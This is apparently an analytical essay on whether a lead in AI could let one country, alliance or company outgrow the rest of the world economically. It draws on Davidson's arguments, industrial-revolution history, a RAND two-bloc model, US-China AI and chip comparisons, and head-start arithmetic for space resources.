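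Davidson suggests two ways for a leader to reach more than half of world output. One is an alliance of the United States, which produces 25 per cent by his rounded figures, with the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5). Their shares add up to 50.5 per cent, so the alliance would lose its majority if Australia left. South Korea and Taiwan, which he leaves out, would add about two points, but the alliance would still need nearly the whole European Union. The other way is for the United States to repeat what Britain did in the Industrial Revolution.

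### Whether Britain did it

According to Davidson, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The US share is already 25 per cent, and eight times that would exceed 100 per cent, so he multiplies the ratio of US output to everyone else's instead. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of the total. China, whose share he puts at about 20 per cent, would go from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of the total.

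The arithmetic is correct, but his footnote gives the period as 1500 to 1900, and the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760. With the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose long-run figures are the best known, the result depends heavily on the starting date.

| Period | Britain's share of world output | Increase in its ratio to the rest | American share after the same increase |
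|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1913 | 1.1% to 8.3% | 8.1-fold | 73% |
| 1700–1870 | 2.9% to 9.1% | 3.4-fold | 53% |
| 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.1% | 1.8-fold | 38% |

Most of the eightfold rise therefore either came before the steam engine had much economic effect or took several generations. Measured from 1700, a comparable rise in the American share would bring it to just over half of world output. The early figures are also uncertain. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation".

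Manufacturing is a fairer test, since Davidson is writing about economies driven by machines, and Britain did much better on that measure. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 1.9 per cent in 1750, 19.9 in 1860 and 22.9 in 1880. By 1900 it had dropped to 18.5 per cent, and the United States had overtaken it, rising from 0.1 per cent in 1750 to 23.6. On these figures, even Britain, the pioneer of industrialisation, never reached a quarter of world manufacturing, though another set, from Fordham University, gives it nearly a third in 1870 and 14 per cent in 1913.

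Fordham's figures also suggest that Britain, the leader, didn't grow faster as it got larger. British industrial output rose by roughly 4.5 per cent a year between the early 1800s and about 1830. From around 1870 to the First World War it rose by 1.8 per cent a year, while Germany's rose by 3.6 per cent. Britain mined about fifteen times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s, but less than two and a half times as much by the early 1880s.

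Historians disagree about how much Britain's rise owed to coal, trade and empire. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in 2000 that Britain industrialised before China partly because it had coal at home and access to raw materials from the New World. Robert Allen thinks success in trade raised British wages, which gave employers a reason to replace workers with machines that ran on cheap coal. Deirdre McCloskey and Joel Mokyr give most of the credit to British inventiveness and think trade followed from it.

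In *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014) estimated how much Britain would have lost without trade, a narrower question that bears directly on Davidson's argument. They modelled Britain, North America and the rest of the world, then cut the land, labour and capital of the other two regions to a twentieth, so that Britain had almost nobody to trade with. This would have lowered British living standards by 3 or 4 per cent in the 1760s and by 25 to 30 per cent in the 1850s. Over those ninety years, Britain had come to rely on selling cloth and other manufactures abroad and buying food and raw cotton. In an earlier paper, they concluded that the rest of the world mattered more to this trade than the American colonies did.

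So industrial leadership made Britain less self-sufficient, whereas a country trying to outgrow the world would want to become more so. Davidson could answer that Britain had to specialise because its workforce was limited, and that a country with unlimited robots could make everything itself. That may be true eventually, but not in the first years after AGI, when there would still be few robots.

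Britain is also an awkward precedent for a route to dominance that is supposed to avoid aggression. Clark and colleagues begin their paper by describing how Britain fought frequent wars against France for more than a century, then used its control of the seas to gain access to raw materials and markets around the world.

History somewhat better supports a version of Davidson's argument in which a group of countries, rather than one, outgrows the rest. By Macmillan's figures, Europe and the United States together made 23 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1750 and 86 per cent in 1900. Over the same period China's share fell from 33 per cent to 6, and that of India and what is now Pakistan fell from nearly 25 per cent to less than 2. The industrial countries took 150 years to outgrow everyone else as a group, and no member of the group outgrew the others.

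### Doing without foreign suppliers

Output in Davidson's equation is a single quantity, but a real economy needs roads, robots, solar panels and thousands of other things that can't replace one another. No country makes all of them. Chips are the hardest case because different countries carry out different essential steps in making them. If the United States stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print the most advanced chips.

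Davidson replies that a fast-growing country could withstand the disruption. Suppose an abrupt end to trade cut everyone's output to a third. At 3 per cent growth, recovery would take 37 years. If output doubled every year, it would take 19 months, and if it doubled every week, 11 days. A country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It might not need to stop trading, since by threatening to stop it could persuade others to accept terms that kept it ahead. Davidson thinks it could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

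This reply depends on the generous assumption, among others, that both sides lose the same share of their output. If a leader with 72 per cent of world output shrank to a quarter of its former size and the rest of the world lost only a third, the leader's economy would be slightly smaller than the rest of the world's. A country that designs AI but imports much of its chip-making equipment could well be hurt more than the countries that supply it.

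The other assumption is that fast growth continues after the break. The leader would be giving up chips and machinery that its growth depended on, so its economy might not keep doubling every year while it replaces them. Withdrawing gradually would avoid the worst of this, but it would give other countries years of warning to find new suppliers and customers.

### Whether the winning bloc would stay together

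Davidson asks what would happen if 51 people out of 100, each with an equal share of the economy, formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If each new majority split the same way, only two people would be left in the bloc after seven rounds. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, and an ally of the United States might reason the same way.

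He offers four reasons why this might not stop anyone. People take risks, as coup leaders do even though they may be overthrown in turn. Members of a bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use to exclude the rest. AI might let members make promises they could not break. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the reasons about shared ideology and a single country's government most persuasive.

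The fourth is strong, but it helps only a country that can pass half of world output on its own. An alliance has to depend on ideology or promises. When Leicht spoke to 80,000 Hours in June 2026, the American government had temporarily kept Anthropic's Fable model off the market everywhere because officials worried about its hacking abilities. Leicht thought people were reading too much into the episode, since Americans had lost access too. Even so, he said, it had shaken a lot of people and made controls on exporting AI models much more likely. America's allies evidently could not be sure of getting its best AI, despite their shared democratic values.

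Davidson's remaining objection, that other countries would copy the leader's technology, is the one that worries him most.

### Whether six months would be enough for a small country

A reader who debated the essay with Davidson thought he was too cautious. The reader argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in AI, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold, six months of research would equal fifty years at the old pace. Engineers elsewhere might take months to work out how a new product worked, and by then it would be obsolete.

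Davidson conceded that a six-month lead during very rapid AI progress might, by his estimate, be like having a thousand times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast. But he expects progress in AI software to slow at some point as the easy gains run out, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still had years of growth left by then, those countries would have time to catch up. To stay ahead, the leader would need more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its lead in AI disappeared.

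A small country would have to grow extremely fast to match the output of the rest of the world. Israel, for example, produces about half a per cent of world output. To match everyone else within six months, even if other economies stopped growing, its economy would have to double nearly eight times, or about once every 24 days. With the one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar suggest for early robot factories, an economy would grow by 41 per cent during a six-month lead. If output doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold over the same period.

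The reader answered that vastly superhuman AI might design tiny self-copying machines within three months, skipping the slow stage. He put the probability between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5. The reader also withdrew part of the Israeli example, because a rival with more than ten times as much computing power would probably catch up quickly. They still disagree about how soon factories could double in weeks, and nobody has evidence from real factories that would settle it.

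China, unlike Israel, already has a fifth of world output, by Davidson's figures, and an enormous manufacturing industry. He thinks it could pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if building the most advanced AI required a lot of new industry. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, lists a November 2026 podcast in which he discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

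### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. He considers it unlikely, but "surprisingly plausible".

First, the company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate its own research, then use its better AI to attract investment and buy up most of the world's computing power. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. A company that did this would control almost all the world's high-quality cognitive work for some months or years, though it would still have hardly any factories.

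The company would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else owned before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, or four times annual output. A company that spent $1 trillion a year couldn't buy that much in time, but if it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could double every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

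| Doubling time | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

The plan fails unless the company's capital doubles extremely fast. At one doubling a year, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Accelerating growth would help. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of capital, the first doubling could take about 2.4 months. That acceleration is within the range that Davidson and Hadshar expect for falling robot costs.

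The $400 trillion target may also be too high, because it includes houses, offices and roads that don't make robots. American manufacturing uses $5.4 trillion of capital and produces about a sixth of the world's manufactured output, so the world's factories might hold about $30 trillion of capital. A company starting with $1 trillion could match that in five doublings instead of nine, with almost eight weeks for each. The $30 trillion leaves out the mines and power stations the company would also need.

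Davidson originally measured the company's lead from when it reached AGI. He later decided to measure it from when rapid gains in AI software ended, because until then the company would still be ahead in AI and could keep improving its robots. This made the scenario more plausible to him. In a rough later model, the most promising version had a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots whose numbers doubled in about a month at first and then faster, but he would still bet against it.

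A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse to sell anything that would help a rival, whereas American firms compete with one another and would each profit from selling to foreigners. The company's main weakness is that some government would control the courts, the police and the army wherever it built its factories. Davidson thinks that government would have very strong reasons to intervene, because the company's industrial power could become military power.

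### What other countries could bargain with

Leicht thinks other countries could secure part of the gains by controlling things the leader needs. Every chip in an American data centre depends on ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment. A drug designed by an AI still needs somebody to run the trials and build the plant. His favourite example is a robot factory full of sensors, which tests an American model's suggestions for better ways to make a component and sends the results back to the model. He thinks such a factory might be almost as hard to build as the AI.

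Leicht wants governments to protect these assets now, while their owners don't yet know what they are worth. If an American investor offered a few billion dollars for a German manufacturer that looks worth a few hundred million today, he would have Germany block the sale. He also suggests that countries build data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access to the same models that American customers get. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington on those countries' behalf.

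Who gains from such deals depends partly on how many AI companies there are. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to build new robots in German factories. A single AI company could charge enough to keep most of the profit. If several competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of it, and the German government could tax the robots because they would be in Germany. The reader who disagreed with him about Israel was sceptical of this too. He pointed out that in 1500 most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe, and several European powers were competing, but the Europeans still ended up with most of the gains.

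Leicht thinks that even with bottlenecks, the United States could cut off a European country with much less harm to itself than that country would suffer by cutting off the United States. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, adds that the United States would have an incentive to rebuild foreign factories at home and then do without the originals.

Cotton is a discouraging precedent for using a bottleneck as leverage. In 1861 the American South withheld its cotton, expecting the shortage in British mills to force Britain to recognise the Confederacy. The mills did suffer, but Brazil, Egypt and above all India sharply increased their exports, and Britain never recognised the South. A bottleneck gives the most leverage when nobody else can supply the same thing, and ASML's position is much stronger than a cotton planter's. Davidson thinks ASML could refuse a leader's terms, wait six months and deal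 with the runner-up instead. The reader replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire its staff or go straight to its suppliers. Davidson still expects that to delay the leader by many months, because ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output. If the leader were only six months ahead, the delay could use up its whole lead.

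## Whether followers catch up

A follower can buy a leader's new machine, take it apart and copy it, without having to work out how to make it from scratch. Davidson is less certain about this objection than about anything else in his Forethought essay.

AI has spread through copying. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying, and improving on, training methods that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a problem, it published a graph of that improvement. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Selling access to a model also helps rivals, who can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Davidson also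 thinks no government could realistically stop a rival from getting a chip or robot to take apart.

He also expects the new industry to grow mostly outside the leading country, as in his example of American AI directing German factories. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and robots built abroad would build the next generation of robots there.

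To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer, and foreign customers might turn to Chinese AI instead. Shutting out other democracies would also offend many Americans. Davidson can imagine two situations in which a government would forbid the sales anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the state and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might together try to outgrow authoritarian countries, and he thinks they have already begun to do so by restricting chip sales.

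The argument about foreign factories is strongest for the first years after AGI, when existing plants and human workers still matter. It weakens once robots can build an industry from scratch. It hardly applies to the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues describe, because the Moon has no foreign factories to hire, though a rival could still copy the designs.

### Whether AI would keep secrets better than people

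In the past, technology often spread abroad through people who knew how to build it. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America and rebuilt the spinning machines there largely from memory.

One reply to the diffusion objection is that AI systems would do the research instead of people and would leak less. Rivals cannot hire away an AI researcher. Its owner can record everything it writes and give each copy only the information it needs. Davidson also raises, as an open question, whether the owner could train all the copies to refuse to help foreigners imitate a product. A company cannot reliably take any of these measures with ten thousand human engineers.

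However, an AI's whole skill is stored in one file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that it learns in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model that anyone can download, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Slater took one man's knowledge of one industry with him, but a thief who copied a leading model's weights would have the researcher itself and could run as many copies as he had chips for. Replacing people with AI would therefore probably make leaks rarer but much more damaging.

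A company that kept its best model entirely to itself would be safe from distillation, but it would lose the sales that pay for its chips.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, built a mathematical model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* to find out when a lead in AI fades and when it grows. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

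The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks three gaps between them. T is the gap in how good their AI is, D the gap in how widely they use it, and H the gap in the hardware that runs it. All are logarithms, so zero means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, the yearly change in each gap is:

change in T = aT + b × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

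change in D = cT − dD − e × (D − H, if D is larger)

change in H = mY − gH

Y is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly, Y equals T plus D, or T plus H when hardware is scarce. During the leader's head start, each equation also includes an added fixed amount.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| a | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
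| b | How much a bloc's AI improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| c | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| d | How fast a gap in use closes by itself | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| e | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| g | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| m | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The coefficient *a* represents the diffusion argument. If it is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader's better AI helps the leader improve, and the gap closes by itself. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. If *a* is positive, the leader's AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy it, which Sytsma likens to an intelligence explosion.

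The gap can widen even when *a* is negative, because better AI gets used more, and more use improves it further. When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if *b* × *c* is larger than −*a* × *d*. If *a* is −0.2 and *d* is 0.2, that threshold is 0.04. The gap then shrinks if *b* and *c* are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, and widens if both are 0.3, because their product is 0.09.

When hardware is scarce, wider use has to wait for more chips and data centres, and the leader can pull ahead only by spending its extra income on them. The condition becomes *b* × *m* > −*a* × (*g* − *m*). If *a* is −0.2 and *g* is 0.2, *b* must be above 0.2 at the top of the range for *m*, which Sytsma equates with a country spending 10 per cent of GDP on AI hardware in a wartime effort. At the bottom of the range, which he bases on recent spending of about 0.3 per cent of world GDP, *b* would have to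 be above 13, but it can't exceed 1. This second loop therefore requires a country to spend heavily on hardware.

If *a* is positive, both conditions hold whatever the other coefficients are. The table leaves out all the other links and shows how *a* affects the technology of a leader that starts 50 per cent ahead.

| Value of a | Leader's technology compared with the follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|
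| −0.30 | 1.001 times |
| −0.14 | 1.02 times |
| 0 | 1.5 times |
| 0.10 | 20 times |
| 0.20 | 4 billion times |

The outcome in the last row could not happen in reality, since the model leaves out physical limits. More than a third of the range for *a* lies above 0.20. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, the gap would be very large but finite, rather than growing forever.

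### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for the coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing them at random from these ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, made investment respond quickly or slowly, and followed each run for 20 years. At the top of the range, a two-year head start would leave the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

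| Head start | Lead fades (quick investment) | Hundredfold income gap (quick) | Lead fades (slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. The length of the head start made no real difference to this, because whether the gap widens depends only on the coefficients. A longer head start only makes a gap that would widen anyway reach a hundredfold sooner. The remaining runs also diverged, but many only slightly. Sytsma reports that the leader in these runs was about 30 per cent richer on average after 20 years.

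A hundredfold gap means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades. Because the model measures income per person, a leader with a quarter of its rival's population, as the United States has compared with China, would have about 25 times its rival's total output. That lead is enormous, but it amounts to about 96 per cent of the two countries' combined output, whereas Davidson writes about 99 per cent of the world's.

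Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82. The loop between use and improvement produced the gap on its own in only two, because a shortage of hardware soon limited wider use. A hundredfold gap took about ten years on average in runs where AI improved itself, and longer in runs where it did not.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

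Sytsma warns against reading the table as a forecast that the leader has about an even chance of getting a hundred times richer. The results depend on how he drew the coefficients. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive *a* builds in the assumption that the technology gap widens by itself, and all of those runs diverged. A little over half of the rest converged.

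His counts suggest that the simulation's result depends mostly on what one assumes about self-improving AI. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*, meaning a gap that widens itself, and 1,942 of these, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative *a* did. Assuming a one-in-ten chance of a self-widening gap would therefore produce a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of runs, and assuming no chance would lower that to about 5 per cent.

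The upper limit of 0.50 has weak support because it depends on an assumption about how much of the leader's extra speed survives copying by the follower, which is what the two sides of the diffusion debate disagree about. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves fast enough to double its effective computing power every six months, and supposes that automated research would make this four times faster. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. Multiplying these gives 0.53 a year.

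The last step is doubtful too. If the leader's software improves faster than its followers' by a constant amount, the gap grows by the same 0.53 every year. In the model, *a* multiplies the gap, so a larger gap grows by more each year. The yearly increases match only when the leader is already about 2.7 times ahead.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In the stronger of two policies, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to build more data centres. The table shows how often this policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared within 20 years.

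| | Weak policy | Medium policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| AI does not improve itself | 30% | 68% | 93% |

A milder policy of limiting how widely other countries adopted the leader's AI worked less than 1 per cent of the time when AI could improve itself and 10 to 19 per cent when it could not.

These results depend on how large an effect Sytsma assumed the policies have. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, so an *a* of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps widening. A policy that stopped the leader's AI research would do better, though it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose one. That country would have to control something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

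Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. His figures support this for self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early. They support it less well in the other runs, where strong denial worked nearly as well when it started somewhat later, and strengthening the policy tripled its success rate.

Sytsma's model has no alliances, no war and no political response to being left behind, except for the policies he adds by hand. The two blocs don't trade goods, each makes a single product, and they save the same share of their income however far apart they grow. The model assumes that AI can do any human job and always does what its operators intend. It leaves out space, so it can't be used to judge whether asteroids or sunlight would make a lead permanent. Sytsma also leaves open whether a much richer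 bloc could coerce a poorer one.

The model also assumes that the same bloc has the head start in technology, use and hardware. It would take a different model to study a contest in which one country had the best AI and the other had most of the factories, and this omission matters for the present rivalry.

### How earlier technologies spread

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), followed 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies have spread much faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later estimated that steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while personal computers and mobile phones took about 15 years. They also found that, after adoption, rich countries used new technologies far more intensively than poor ones, and that this difference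 had grown.

A single large rival that kept up would be enough to prevent dominance, so the fastest followers matter more than the average country. Some East Asian countries have gained on the United States quickly. On Maddison's figures, Japan's income per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to four-fifths in 1990. South Korea's rose from 9 per cent in 1950 to 63 per cent in 2008, and China's from 5 per cent in 1978 to 22 per cent in 2008. These countries bought, licensed and copied foreign technology, educated their workers, and invested a very large share of their output.

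Only 13 of the 101 economies that the World Bank counted as middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008. Even these 13 took decades to do so, during which the United States grew by only 2 or 3 per cent a year. China at its best grew by about 10 per cent a year, which would be far too slow to keep pace with a leader whose output doubled annually. Followers could keep up with an industrial explosion only if copying sped up as much as invention did.

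Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether inventing a technology first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which change many industries at once. In the late nineteenth century, German companies led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals. The United States still overtook Germany, in Ding's account, because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through the rest of industry. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms used computers across more of the economy.

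This process is slow. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took another 20 years to reach half. Owners had to redesign their buildings before the motors were worth installing.

Ding's history supports both sides. It weakens the idea that whichever country builds AGI first wins, since a rival might put it to better use. But it also means that followers need more than a copy of a technology, and that a country that uses technology well can stay ahead for a long time. Ding doubts that China spreads technology as well as it invents it. On the other hand, a system that could do all cognitive work would supply the engineers that followers used to lack. The leads in his cases were also all much smaller than Davidson's argument requires.

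Weapons are a special case because governments guard them more closely than dyes. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete, and within about three years Germany had a comparable ship in service. By Gilli and Gilli's figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge needed to make the components work together is tacit, meaning engineers learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. Stolen plans therefore don't help a country much if it lacks the engineers and suppliers.

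Their main example is China's J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and at first relied on Russian engines. The example looks less one-sided now, since by the mid-2020s China was fitting Chinese engines and had built more J-20s than the United States ever built F-22s. China caught up in numbers because the United States had stopped producing the F-22 in 2011.

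Robots and chip factories are probably more like fighter jets than dyes. But AI could make tacit knowledge easy to copy. If a model learned to tune a jet engine, a leader could copy that skill to all its factories within days, and anyone who stole the model could do the same.

### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Estimates of China's lag in AI depend on how it is measured. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have reached the same level seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's AI Index said in 2026 that the performance gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March (Business Today, 2026). Both findings can be true, because a small difference in scores may take months to make up.

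Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with the chips to run these models can be a follower in the AI race. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A country with no AI company of its own can therefore have a model about three months behind the best. Other estimates of the lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI put the average for open models at four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models could complete.

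The gap between open and closed models looks wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. Franzen reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an older version of Artificial Analysis's index. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version based mostly on private questions or answers, and the lead of closed models over open ones grew from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi 46. The different tasks may explain some of the change, but *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate because companies can tune a model to a public test.

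In July 2026 Moonshot said that an earlier model, Kimi K3, was about as good as the best American models. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls it probably the most capable Chinese model, but contrasts the company's claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments. That assessment, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included testing whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks.

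On such hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has broadly held since. On three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as an Anthropic model released in June.

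All these estimates compare released models. If American companies hold back stronger systems than their Chinese rivals do, the real gap is longer.

If a follower's industry were seven months behind the leader's, as its AI is, the leader's industry would be about 1 per cent larger at today's growth rates, 50 per cent larger if output doubled every year, and 128 times as large if output doubled every month. So today's gap would lead to dominance only if industry grew far faster than most people expect in the first years, or if self-improving AI made the gap much longer.

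### What chip export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It later tightened the rules, and Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions on machinery. American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. By July 2026, after Kimi K3's release, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

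The controls have not stopped China from building models close to the best. The lag of open models on AISI's hacking tests shrank while the controls were in force. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, smuggled in others, rented computers abroad and learned to train models more cheaply. But nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

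The effect is easier to see in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. In the terms of Sytsma's model, the technology gap is months and the hardware gap is fivefold. The hardware gap would matter a great deal once AI was doing most of the work, because a country with a fifth of the chips could run only about a fifth as many AI workers, however good its model was. Nathan Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability.

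China, however, leads the United States in factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half of that year's installations worldwide, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. If an industrial explosion began with existing factories, China would start with more of them, and it might need only AI that was nearly as good as the United States' to catch up.

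Controls also give the follower a strong reason to make the restricted goods itself. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced chip-printing machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of such a machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Companies elsewhere began selling chips made this way in 2019, so if China succeeded in 2030 it would be about 11 years behind. If output were doubling every year, an 11-year delay would leave the follower's industry 2,048 times smaller than the leader's.

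## Whether the first arrival in space can keep others out

A country whose industry was 2,048 times larger than its rival's could still lose that lead if it ran into physical limits while the rival kept growing. But even a rival that copied the leader's machines couldn't use asteroids the leader had already turned into machines. So a leader that took enough of the resources in space before its rivals arrived might stay ahead permanently.

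### Davidson's second argument

Davidson calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument in his Forethought essay. He suggests that a country could outgrow the rest of the world by taking unclaimed resources, such as the high seas and especially the sunlight that misses the Earth. The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the light the Sun gives off, so collecting the rest could multiply economic output by about a billion if raw materials didn't run short.

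The effect on the balance between countries would depend on how they divided the resources. They might take shares in proportion to their economies, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output got 60 per cent of the sunlight. Going into space would then make no country more dominant, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. In Davidson's example, better technology has given the United States 90 per cent of world output. If everyone stayed on Earth, the others would catch up once there was nothing left to invent, but if the United States took 90 per cent of the solar system before then, it would keep that share.

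Alternatively, a country with 60 per cent of world output might get more than 90 per cent of the resources in space because it arrived first. That would give it a dominance it did not have on Earth. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. He notes that other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected to lose everything, though the leader might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

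Proportional shares of space resources should worry only people who already think one country could outgrow the rest on Earth, but a modest lead would be enough to start a winner-takes-all outcome.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose countries A and B each start the same small industry in space, and both industries triple every year, as Metzger and colleagues assume. If A starts one year earlier, its industry stays three times as large as B's, and if it starts five years earlier, 243 times as large. When the two industries together use all the sunlight, A has 75 per cent of it in the first case and 99.6 per cent in the second.

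| A's head start | A's final share if both triple every year | A's final share if both double every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 7 months | 65% | 60% |
| 1 year | 75% | 67% |
| 2 years | 90% | 80% |
| 5 years | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10 years | 99.998% | 99.9% |

Chinese AI models lag American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. If the same lag carried over into space, the leader would get a clear majority but would be far from total control.

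An early start matters more than a bigger economy. If A lands 50 per cent more machinery than B on the same day, A ends up with 60 per cent of the sunlight, which is Davidson's proportional case. If A also starts a year earlier, it ends up with 82 per cent. Fast growth and a lead of a few years are therefore enough to produce a winner-takes-all result, even if the leader does nothing to shut others out.

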